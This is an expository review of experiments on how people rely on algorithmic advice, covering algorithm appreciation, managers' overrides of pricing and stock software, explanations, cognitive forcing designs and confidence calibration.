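Logg, Minson and Moore reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, others that it came from earlier participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The gaps were similar when people forecast songs' chart positions and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to advice from other people than from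 an algorithm.

The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. None of Logg's participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. Participants' choices also depended on whose estimate the algorithm was compared with. When Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task for another experiment, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own.

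The measures also differ. A person who moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate has given it considerable weight, but might still prefer their own answer if forced to choose. Even the 66% is well above the 47% who accepted the unalterable model in Study 2 of the adjustable-forecast experiments, which also used the airline task. Those participants had read the model's average error, and their choice covered 20 forecasts instead of one. Either of these differences could explain the gap, as could differences in the samples and the payment.

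People who show appreciation in this sense can still rely too little on an algorithm. Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people. An average of that many guesses should get nearly full weight against one person's guess, but participants moved their estimates only 34% of the way towards it. In a further experiment, 70 national security professionals gave less weight than 301 lay people to advice, whether human or algorithmic. Among those who received an algorithm's advice, the lay people made more accurate forecasts. The accuracy comparison covers only three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong.

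Meta-analyses published in 2025 also suggest that people's attitudes to AI depend on the setting. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled studies that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans (163 studies, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*). People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than a human and thought the decision did not require personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred the human. The preference for AI was stronger in stated attitudes than in behaviour, which is another reason to measure reliance directly. In consumer research, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a mild average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, across 440 results from 76,142 participants. They describe this aversion as dependent on context, quick to change and often an artefact of how researchers study it.

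*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments that tried to reduce aversion in various ways. The average effect was significant but small (0.23), so the increase from 32% to 76% in Study 1 is probably larger than such measures usually achieve.

### Managers who override prices and stock

Businesses can measure the effect of an override in profit, but officials who override risk scores in child welfare or bail cases rarely can. Businesses' staff may also know things that are missing from the data. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested the value of this knowledge in a year-long experiment with a US car parts retailer, described in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). The retailer's software recommended underperforming products to remove from particular stores, and its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations.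 The retailer carried out the buyers' overrides in some stores, chosen at random, and ignored them in the others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

For products new to the market, however, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The total effect of overrides was negative because most car parts were mature or declining products, for which the algorithm did better. A new part has no sales history for a model to learn from, but the buyers talked regularly to manufacturers, who know early which parts are selling because dealers buy replacement parts directly from them while a car is under warranty. This explanation comes from interviews, but it fits the pattern of gains and losses.

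Managers don't seem to concentrate their overrides enough on the cases where they know more. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports on a study of managers using a parts model. The odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new product than for a five-year-old part.

A company can also try to block the bad overrides and keep the good ones. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested this at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and its price stands unless a category manager lowers it further. These managers follow fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they choose one discount for all countries.

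Zalando's software ranked the managers' proposed prices by comparing the predicted profit margin at each one with the margin at the algorithm's price. In the first experiment, the researchers blocked a random selection of the worst-ranked half of the overrides for 15 days. Products with blocked overrides had 30% higher prices, 65% lower sales and 237% higher profit than products whose overrides went ahead. The percentage increase in profit is probably so large because some products lost money at the managers' prices, which made the total profit in that group small.

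A second experiment covered the whole range in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of rank. Blocking cut revenue by 38% on products for which managers had proposed a new price, with no significant effect on profit. But blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, so filtering overrides by predicted quality could work better than accepting or blocking them all. However, the ranking relies on the company's own forecasts, so filtering may block an override based on something a manager has noticed that isn't reflected in those forecasts. Two weeks may also be too short to show the cost of unsold clothes.

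Adjustments to demand forecasts have a similarly mixed record. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward adjustments typically improved it, particularly if large.

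A cap on adjustments worked well in the laboratory, and a cap of 10 points does little harm when the forecaster has no extra information. But it would stop a planner from making a big correction after hearing that a major customer is about to leave. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite a study of supply-chain companies by Fildes, Goodwin and others, in which experts' large adjustments reduced error and their small ones did not help. For such cases, Dietvorst's team suggests letting forecasters change a few forecasts by any amount, though this method gave inconsistent results in the team's own experiments.

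Some overrides have little to do with extra knowledge. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommended markdowns to managers. Managers followed the software more often when it predicted a product would sell out before the sale ended, apparently because they paid more attention to stock and sales than to revenue. Managers in Zara's own stores also overrode it more when they had more prices to set. Zara then changed the information it showed managers, to draw their attention to revenue, and both adherence and revenue rose. According to IESE Insight, feedback that made their revenue results easier to interpret strongly affected the managers who had overridden the software most.

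People may benefit from advice based only on their own past judgement. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled each salesperson's pricing at an aluminium retailer and showed salespeople their own model's price while they prepared a quote. The salespeople still chose the final price, and profit on these quotes was 11% higher than in a control group. The models lacked information the salespeople had about the customer, so the benefit may have come from more consistent pricing.

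The form of control may matter as much as the amount. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast that went into the inventory algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation, whereas overriding the algorithm's final recommendations had reduced profitability by 5.77% at the car-parts retailer. One possible reason is that the merchants could contribute what they knew about demand and leave the rest to the software. The two experiments differed in other ways, so a direct comparison would need both kinds of control in the same trial. New products alone are unlikely to explain the gain, because the web appendix lists only 521 of the 17,476 products in their growth stage.

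## Showing the reasons beside the advice

The merchants who improved an inventory system's demand forecasts probably knew things about their customers that the software did not. A doctor looking at a sepsis alert may have no such advantage, but she still has to decide whether the alert is wrong. Designers add explanations largely to help her decide. If the screen shows why the software raised the alert, she can check whether the reason makes sense for this patient, then follow or reject the advice.

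### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the patient is a man of 71 with a temperature of 38.9 °C, a pulse of 124 and a raised white-cell count. The software puts his risk of sepsis at 34%, and the hospital has set the alert at 30%. The screen could explain the alert in several ways:

- *Feature attribution* shows how much each input contributed: the pulse added 9 points to the risk, the white-cell count 7 and his age 4. For a text, the software highlights the influential words, and for an X-ray it colours the influential regions in a heat map.
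- *Similar examples* are past cases that resemble this one: five earlier patients with comparable records, three of whom had sepsis.
- A *counterfactual* is a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output: with a pulse below 110, his risk would have been 27% and the alert would have stayed off.
- A *readable model* is simple enough to need no separate explanation. The score might give two points for a pulse above 120, one for a high white-cell count and so on, and raise the alert at five points.

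Software often produces the attributions for a complex model in a separate step. LIME, a widely used method, varies the case slightly, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Its explanation is therefore an approximation and can misdescribe what the complex model did. A points system shows the doctor the calculation itself.

Each of these explanations could expose some errors. For instance, the similar patients might all be recovering from surgery when her patient is not. But the explanations mainly describe how the algorithm reached its output, and none shows whether this man's fast pulse comes from an infection or a panic attack.

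### An algorithm about as accurate as its users

Many early studies reported that people decided more accurately when they were shown explanations for an algorithm's advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in the studies it compared, the algorithm alone did better than the person and the algorithm together. In one of them, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the algorithm's answers and explanations, but the algorithm alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an algorithm is that much more accurate than its users, the improvement could have come entirely from people following its advice more often.

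Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and cases on which the algorithm was about as good as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online, of whom about 100 completed each version of each task. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and others did the same with 50 book reviews. The algorithm was right on 84% of each set, while unaided people in pilot tests had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. A third group answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) that tested logic, on which the algorithm scored 65% and pilot participants 67%. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right. They earned 5 cents for every correct answer and a bonus for exceeding 90%, which nobody could do by copying the algorithm.

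One group worked unaided, another saw the algorithm's answer and its confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

Advice with a confidence figure raised accuracy on the beer reviews to 89%, compared with 82% for the unaided group. Also highlighting the words behind the algorithm's answer gave 88%, not significantly different from 89%. On all three tasks, participants with advice did better than both the unaided group and the algorithm, but explanations did not significantly increase this synergy on any of them.

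The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, participants who saw the case for the algorithm's answer did better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong, because the explanation made them readier to accept the advice either way. On the book reviews, however, when the algorithm was wrong, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence alone. People working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews that the algorithm got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues think that participants may have noticed these obvious errors and learned to discount the advice. In a sample of written accounts, 30% of the participants with book reviews described mostly ignoring the algorithm, compared with 11% of those with LSAT questions.

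One remedy is to show the argument for the other side too. The researchers tried highlighting the evidence for both answers, and also an adaptive version that did so only when the algorithm's confidence was low. The adaptive version made participants less likely to agree with low-confidence advice, but no more accurate overall. The make-up of the review sets may explain why. The 25 reviews with the lowest confidence contained 7 of the algorithm's 8 errors, so the confidence figure already showed participants where nearly all the errors were. But the advice on the other 18 was right, so being more sceptical of all 25 helps only someone who can pick out the 7 errors. Highlighting an argument for each answer does not show which argument is better.

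Better explanations did not solve the problem either. Among participants with beer reviews, 53% rated the explanations useful when one of the researchers selected the highlighted phrases by hand, compared with 38% when they were selected automatically, but accuracy did not improve significantly. In the written accounts, 138 participants (42%) mentioned using the explanations. Only 17 (5%) described using them to check the algorithm's reasoning, while 29 used the highlights to skim. Readers who stop at highlighted praise can miss a complaint later in the review.

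### A readable model and a heat map

People might get more from a model they can read in full than from highlighted words. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had already tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some saw the formula, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same price, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

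In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced 12 apartments. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions for the ordinary apartments no more closely than the other groups did, although the model was more accurate than they were. Participants who could see a formula were also less likely to correct the two inflated prices than those who saw only the model's output.

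The researchers attribute this to information overload, meaning that people who were busy with the formula overlooked the unusual apartment. Two later experiments fit this explanation. When participants had to estimate a price before they saw the model, those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, which the formula had not done, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

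These participants were lay people, and clinicians might be expected to notice when a medical algorithm relies on the wrong thing. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study, published in 2023, of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (OR Manager, *Study*, 2023). The participants read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help, they were right about 73% of the time (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

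Healthcare Dive reports that advice from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps on the chest X-rays accompanied it. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps recovered only 2.3 of those points, not a significant improvement. Yet according to the University of Michigan account, the maps showed that the biased model was focusing on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which is a sign of age and not of any of the three diseases.

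Unlike the highlights in the beer reviews, the heat maps did not make the bad advice more persuasive, but they gave clinicians little protection against it. A heat map shows which part of the image influenced the model, but the clinician still has to work out what the model found there and whether it matters. Heat maps may add little to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an algorithm's prediction. With a heat map as well, they reached 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

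### Mazes in which checking was cheap

These failures might come from how people think, or from the effort it takes to use the explanations. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the cause is effort. Reading an argument about a passage of text takes about as much work as reading the passage, so the explanation doesn't make the answer easier to check, and people either do the task themselves or accept the answer. Explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

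They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated algorithm named the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze. When the algorithm was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could find the error.

In the first experiment, the drawn route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), where solving the maze without help was laborious, participants shown the route followed wrong advice less often than those given only the name of the exit. In an exploratory analysis, their overall accuracy was also higher.

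In the second experiment, participants read the same route in words ("left, up, right, up" and so on) and had to follow it step by step. This did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation, and people who read the words followed wrong advice more often than people who saw the line. In the third, only 15 participants saw the part of the route beyond the illegal crossing in blue, and none of them followed wrong advice. In the fourth, participants followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations in harder mazes.

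The maze experiments show that an explanation can reduce over-reliance without an interface that forces people to think. But mazes favour explanation in a way that few real decisions do, because a line through a wall proves that the route is wrong, whereas knowing that a sepsis score rests mainly on the pulse doesn't establish whether the score is right. The blue line is a special case, because software that can detect an illegal crossing could withhold the advice or look for another route. Over-reliance was also much lower in the small mazes to begin with, so explanations had less room to reduce it there.

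### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the choice in words, as a comparison of costs and benefits. One way to write it as a rule is that a check is worthwhile when

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss from following wrong advice > cost of checking.

Skitka's cockpit experiment gave a simple case, in which a glance at the gauges always exposed a wrong directive and the chance of catching it was therefore 1. With a sepsis score, the doctor can look and still miss the error. Suppose the score's advice is wrong in 10% of cases and that following wrong advice does as much harm as losing 60 minutes of her time. (A missed case of sepsis would be far worse. These figures suit a mild error, such as an unnecessary set of tests.)

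| Situation | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Loss (minutes) | Expected gain (minutes) | Cost of check (minutes) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, she reads the whole record | 10% | 80% | 60 | 4.8 | 6 | No |
| A short explanation points to the entry to verify | 10% | 50% | 60 | 3.0 | 2 | Yes |
| A long written explanation | 10% | 80% | 60 | 4.8 | 5 | No |
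| A heat map that is hard to interpret | 10% | 10% | 60 | 0.6 | 1 | No |
| The short explanation makes the advice look safer | 5% (her belief) | 50% | 60 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| No explanation, higher stakes | 10% | 80% | 90 | 7.2 | 6 | Yes |

The short explanation helps as the drawn route did in large mazes. The doctor catches fewer errors with it than by reading the full record, but it takes little enough effort for her to use. The long explanation is like the route described in words, which left checking nearly as laborious as before. In the fifth row, the explanation makes checking easier, but it also lowers the doctor's estimate of how often the advice is wrong, so she stops checking. This is one possible interpretation of the beer review results.

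An honest and convenient explanation can also increase over-reliance. With the higher stakes, a doctor without an explanation reads the whole record and catches 80% of the errors, for a net gain of 1.2 minutes per case. If she gets the short explanation, she verifies one entry instead, because the net gain is 2.5 minutes (4.5 minus 2). This is a better use of her time, but she catches only 50% of the errors, so more wrong advice gets through.

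The rule doesn't account for the chance that a check leads her to reject correct advice. If she does this in 5% of the cases where the advice is correct, and loses 60 minutes each time, checking loses her an average of 2.7 minutes per case (0.9 × 0.05 × 60). The expected gain from the short explanation then falls from 3.0 minutes to 0.3, and the check is no longer worth making.

The theory doesn't require people to do this arithmetic consciously, since Vasconcelos and colleagues suppose that they weigh effort and reward subconsciously. Their experiments show that over-reliance changes in the direction the theory predicts when the effort or reward changes, but not that people switch from trusting to checking at the right point.

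### How large the gain is

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies, reported in 27 articles, in which people chose between set answers. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) People who received advice with explanations did better than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (about 4,589 participants), but that figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanation. People who received explained advice did better than people who received the same kind of advice unexplained by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants).

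In the beer-review experiment, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 or 6 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point.

Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from weaknesses such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after the fact. The extra gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. The gain in low-risk studies was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

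The type of explanation did not account for the variation between studies. Feature attribution had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these figures did not differ significantly. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more. This is compatible with the maze results, where the same route helped when shown as a line but not as a list of words.

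Haag measured accuracy, so even a real gain could have come from people following the advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that makes it possible to separate accuracy from compliance. In it, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 online advertisements were reasonable or too high. They had advice from GPT-5.1, OpenAI's language model, on advertisements chosen so that the advice was right in 75% of cases. The model had judged each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both together. One group of 60 saw only the combined verdict, a second also saw the two separate verdicts, a third saw the combined verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts with an explanation for each.

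Appropriate reliance, which in a yes/no task is the same as accuracy, rose from 61.8% in the first group to 66.9% in the fourth. The published breakdown of decisions gives the following rates:

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 | 63.1% |
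| Combined verdict, explained | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, each explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Across all cases, the fourth group followed the advice 9.3 percentage points more often than the first. If people follow both right and wrong advice more often by that amount, they gain 9.3 points on three-quarters of the cases and lose 9.3 on the other quarter, which raises accuracy by about 4.6 points. That is roughly nine-tenths of the 5.1-point rise, and the small widening of the gap accounts for the rest. Like the more compliant doctor in the hundred-case example, the fourth group caught fewer of the software's errors. Following every piece of advice would have given 75% accuracy, better than any of the groups.

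Explanations alone accounted for 2.1 points of the rise, the difference between the first and third groups. Their effect on accuracy was significant when both ways of showing the verdicts were pooled. They made participants follow correct advice more often but did not detectably change how often participants rejected wrong advice.

Showing people the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications made them more likely to follow the advice when the two verdicts matched. Adherence to right advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict changed almost nothing. A match was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched. Both verdicts also came from the same model,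 so they could share the same mistake.

### Learning from outcomes

The car buyers never found out whether their decisions had been right, so they could not learn when to believe the explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is a general weakness of the research. They re-analysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants were told the correct answer after each case.

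When participants received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than whichever of them did better alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Perhaps participants who saw the outcomes learned which kinds of reasons accompanied correct answers.

The positive figure is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and rests on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, although the pattern kept its direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time. Explanations also do not always help when people receive feedback. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants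 learned the right answer after every review and achieved synergy, but those who saw no explanation did about as well.

Feedback is also harder to provide outside the laboratory. A doctor who gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert may never learn whether the patient needed them, because the patient might have recovered without them. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. Testing their proposal would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive feedback, explanations, both or neither, and measures how well they tell right advice from wrong in later cases.

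### Explanations for auditors, applicants and learners

All these experiments test whether an explanation helps someone decide the case in front of them. An explanation that fails at this can still help people examine the system, challenge its output or learn from it.

An auditor looks for faults that affect many cases. Bansal and colleagues mention a readable pneumonia model that had learned to associate a history of asthma with a lower risk of dying. Medical experts who studied the model as a whole could see that something was wrong. The heat maps in Jabbour's study might also be more useful to a developer, who could compare hundreds of them and notice that the model kept attending to bone density. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the inputs that contribute most to right and to wrong predictions, though it warns that the two sets may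 overlap.

Under the cost-of-checking rule, an audit can be worthwhile when bedside checks are not. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the sepsis software has a fault that would produce wrong advice for 1,000 of its next 20,000 patients (5%). At 60 minutes per error, those errors would take up 1,000 hours. An audit with a 50% chance of finding the fault if it exists is worth up to 100 hours of work (0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000), because finding it would prevent all 1,000 errors, while a doctor who catches the wrong advice for one patient prevents only one.

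A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know what it was based on. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, a counterfactual could show the applicant that a slightly higher income would have changed the result, and she might then discover that the bank had recorded her income wrongly. Haag's analysis found that counterfactuals had almost no effect on accuracy, but that finding is not relevant to this use. The applicant may or may not have a legal right to such an explanation.

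Measuring learning requires a different test, in which people first see explanations and then judge new cases, perhaps without the algorithm. Haag left out studies that gave explanations only after a task, to help with the next one. He also left out studies that asked participants to predict the model's output. People given the two-feature apartment formula did best at such predictions. This skill did not help them catch the model's errors, but it could help an auditor who has to work out how the model will treat new cases.

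## Changing when and how the advice appears

An explanation exposes an error only if the user examines it, and few of the participants who judged beer reviews used the highlighted words to check the algorithm's reasoning. A designer can keep the same advice and explanation but change when they appear, or add a figure that shows how reliable the advice is. *Cognitive forcing* is a step in the interface that makes users think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs prompt doctors to reconsider their first impressions.

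### Replacing an ingredient

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers in the United States. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a separate list of about ten ingredients.

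A simulated algorithm recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the next one down, which was already low in carbohydrate. Anyone who looked carefully at the plate could see the missed ingredient.

In the two ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for four possible replacements. One of these designs also showed a confidence percentage when the algorithm was unsure. The forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but delayed them:

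- *Answer first*: participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- *Wait*: a message claimed for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.
- *Ask for the advice*: the suggestion stayed hidden unless participants clicked a button.

Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each design they used, and the suggestion was wrong on three of the 12.

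| Share of answers | No algorithm | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, suggestion wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed on what to remove | | 64% | 48% |
| Best full replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best full replacement, suggestion wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Wrong suggestion followed in full | | 30% | 26% |

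Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% on the choice of what to remove. On the full decision, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this change was not significant. Even with forcing, participants who received a wrong suggestion did much worse than those who had no algorithm, and overall accuracy did not improve.

There was no overall gain, but the forcing designs changed how people used the advice. The first two rows imply that participants followed right suggestions on what to remove about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. The gap between following right and wrong advice grew from about 8 points to 19, so participants were more discerning with the forcing designs. But right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so the small drop in following them cancelled most of the gain from following fewer wrong ones.

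### Who benefits and who objects

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but these differences were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off mainly on correlations. When the suggestion was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Some may have given low ratings because they noticed the errors, so the ratings may reflect good judgement as well as annoyance.

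The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing raised accuracy on the full decision from 2% to 11% when the suggestion was wrong. In the other half, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both halves gained similar amounts on the simpler choice of what to remove (8% to 29%, and 9% to 26%), so the benefit appears to be unequal mainly on the harder task. The people who gained most also gave forcing significantly lower ratings for trust and preference.

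Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found that enjoying effortful thinking, known as need for cognition, can also make people easier to mislead. They re-analysed two experiments on loan and job applications, focusing on cases where the software was wrong and showed low confidence. People with a high need for cognition were more likely to copy the error when given an explanation of the individual case than when given a general summary of the model, while the others were less likely to. The analysis covers only 133 decisions, and the article's text and regression table imply different rates, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

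A forcing step does not have to involve delay. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, that tested showing people only part of an explanation. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

### What a first answer adds

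Users who answer before seeing the advice have their own answer to compare it with. Suppose a doctor is right on 70 of 100 yes/no cases and the software on 80, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 62 cases and be right on 56 of those (90%). The other 38 cases will include 14 of the software's 20 errors. If the doctor concentrates on these disagreements, the software will be wrong in more than a third of the cases she re-examines, compared with a fifth if she picks cases at random. If she sees the advice before making up her mind, she may agree only because she has seen it, and her agreement then tells her little about whether the advice is right.

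This benefit shrinks when the doctor and the software make the same mistakes. Suppose the doctor is still right on 70 cases overall but is wrong on 12 of the 20 that the software gets wrong. They now agree on 74 cases, including 12 that both get wrong. The doctor has the least reason to recheck cases where they agree, and the agreement may make her more confident in a wrong answer.

She may also become attached to her first answer and reject good advice, as clinicians reading MRI scans tended to do in one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues examined. People can also abandon a good first answer. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reanalyzes an earlier experiment in which people estimated a defendant's risk before seeing an algorithm's estimate. In 36% of cases the first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in 32% of those cases people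 made it less accurate after seeing the advice.

### Students at risk of dropping out

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found that answering before seeing an algorithm's advice increased over-reliance on it. Their 298 online participants imagined working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 real students, they saw grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. A simulated algorithm was right about 11 of the 15. Half of the participants saw its prediction at once, and the others answered first and could change their answer after seeing it. Within each group, about half also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction.

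The people who answered first were right 67% of the time before they saw the advice. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they switched in 35% of cases. They were significantly more likely to end up with the algorithm's wrong answer than people who saw the advice immediately (about 1.6 times the odds). Average final accuracy across the whole study was 73%, the same as the algorithm's.

The procedure also changed the effect of explanations on reported trust. Average trust was higher with explanations than without them among people who answered first (3.34 vs. 3.20 out of 5), but lower among those who saw the advice at once (3.09 vs. 3.25). The explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance in either procedure, and reported trust was only weakly correlated with how often people agreed with the algorithm (r = 0.25).

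Two differences between the tasks could explain the opposite results. First, the photograph in the meal task contained evidence of the error, whereas a student's record can't show for certain whether that student will graduate. Second, the meal task offered about ten ingredients, so when a participant and the algorithm were both wrong, they would often choose different ingredients and the participant would notice the disagreement. The graduation task had only two options, so when both were wrong they had to agree, which falsely confirmed the participant's answer.

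Both studies used online workers. Buçinca and colleagues gave a $3 bonus to the best performer in each batch, while Spillner and colleagues paid everyone the same £3. Participants in the Spillner study came from 29 countries and were 29 years old on average. Over a third were students, so many knew something about university life. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had already worked through a student's record may have been more willing to consider a second opinion.

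Neither result settles what effect answering first has. The 2021 fall in over-reliance is an average over three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly. The 2026 rise is based on four wrong predictions, which were the same for everyone, and other students might have given a different result. Spillner and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an algorithm less often if they had answered first.

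### Three signals of reliability

A designer can show the doctor which cases need thought instead of making her think about every one. A sepsis system could display its overall accuracy ("right 80% of the time"), its confidence in the single case ("90% certain for this patient") or its record on similar cases ("right for 33 of 40 earlier patients like this one"). Overall accuracy helps the doctor decide whether to use the system at all, but it is the same for every patient.

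A confidence score is *calibrated* if the software is right as often as the score implies. Suppose the software marks 60 of 100 cases as 90% certain and the other 40 as 65% certain. If it is right on 54 of the 60 and 26 of the 40, its scores are calibrated and its overall accuracy is 80%. If it were right on 45 of the 60, the 90% score would be overconfident, because the software would be right on only 75% of those cases. A system that displayed 80% for every case could also be calibrated, but its score would be no more useful than the overall accuracy.

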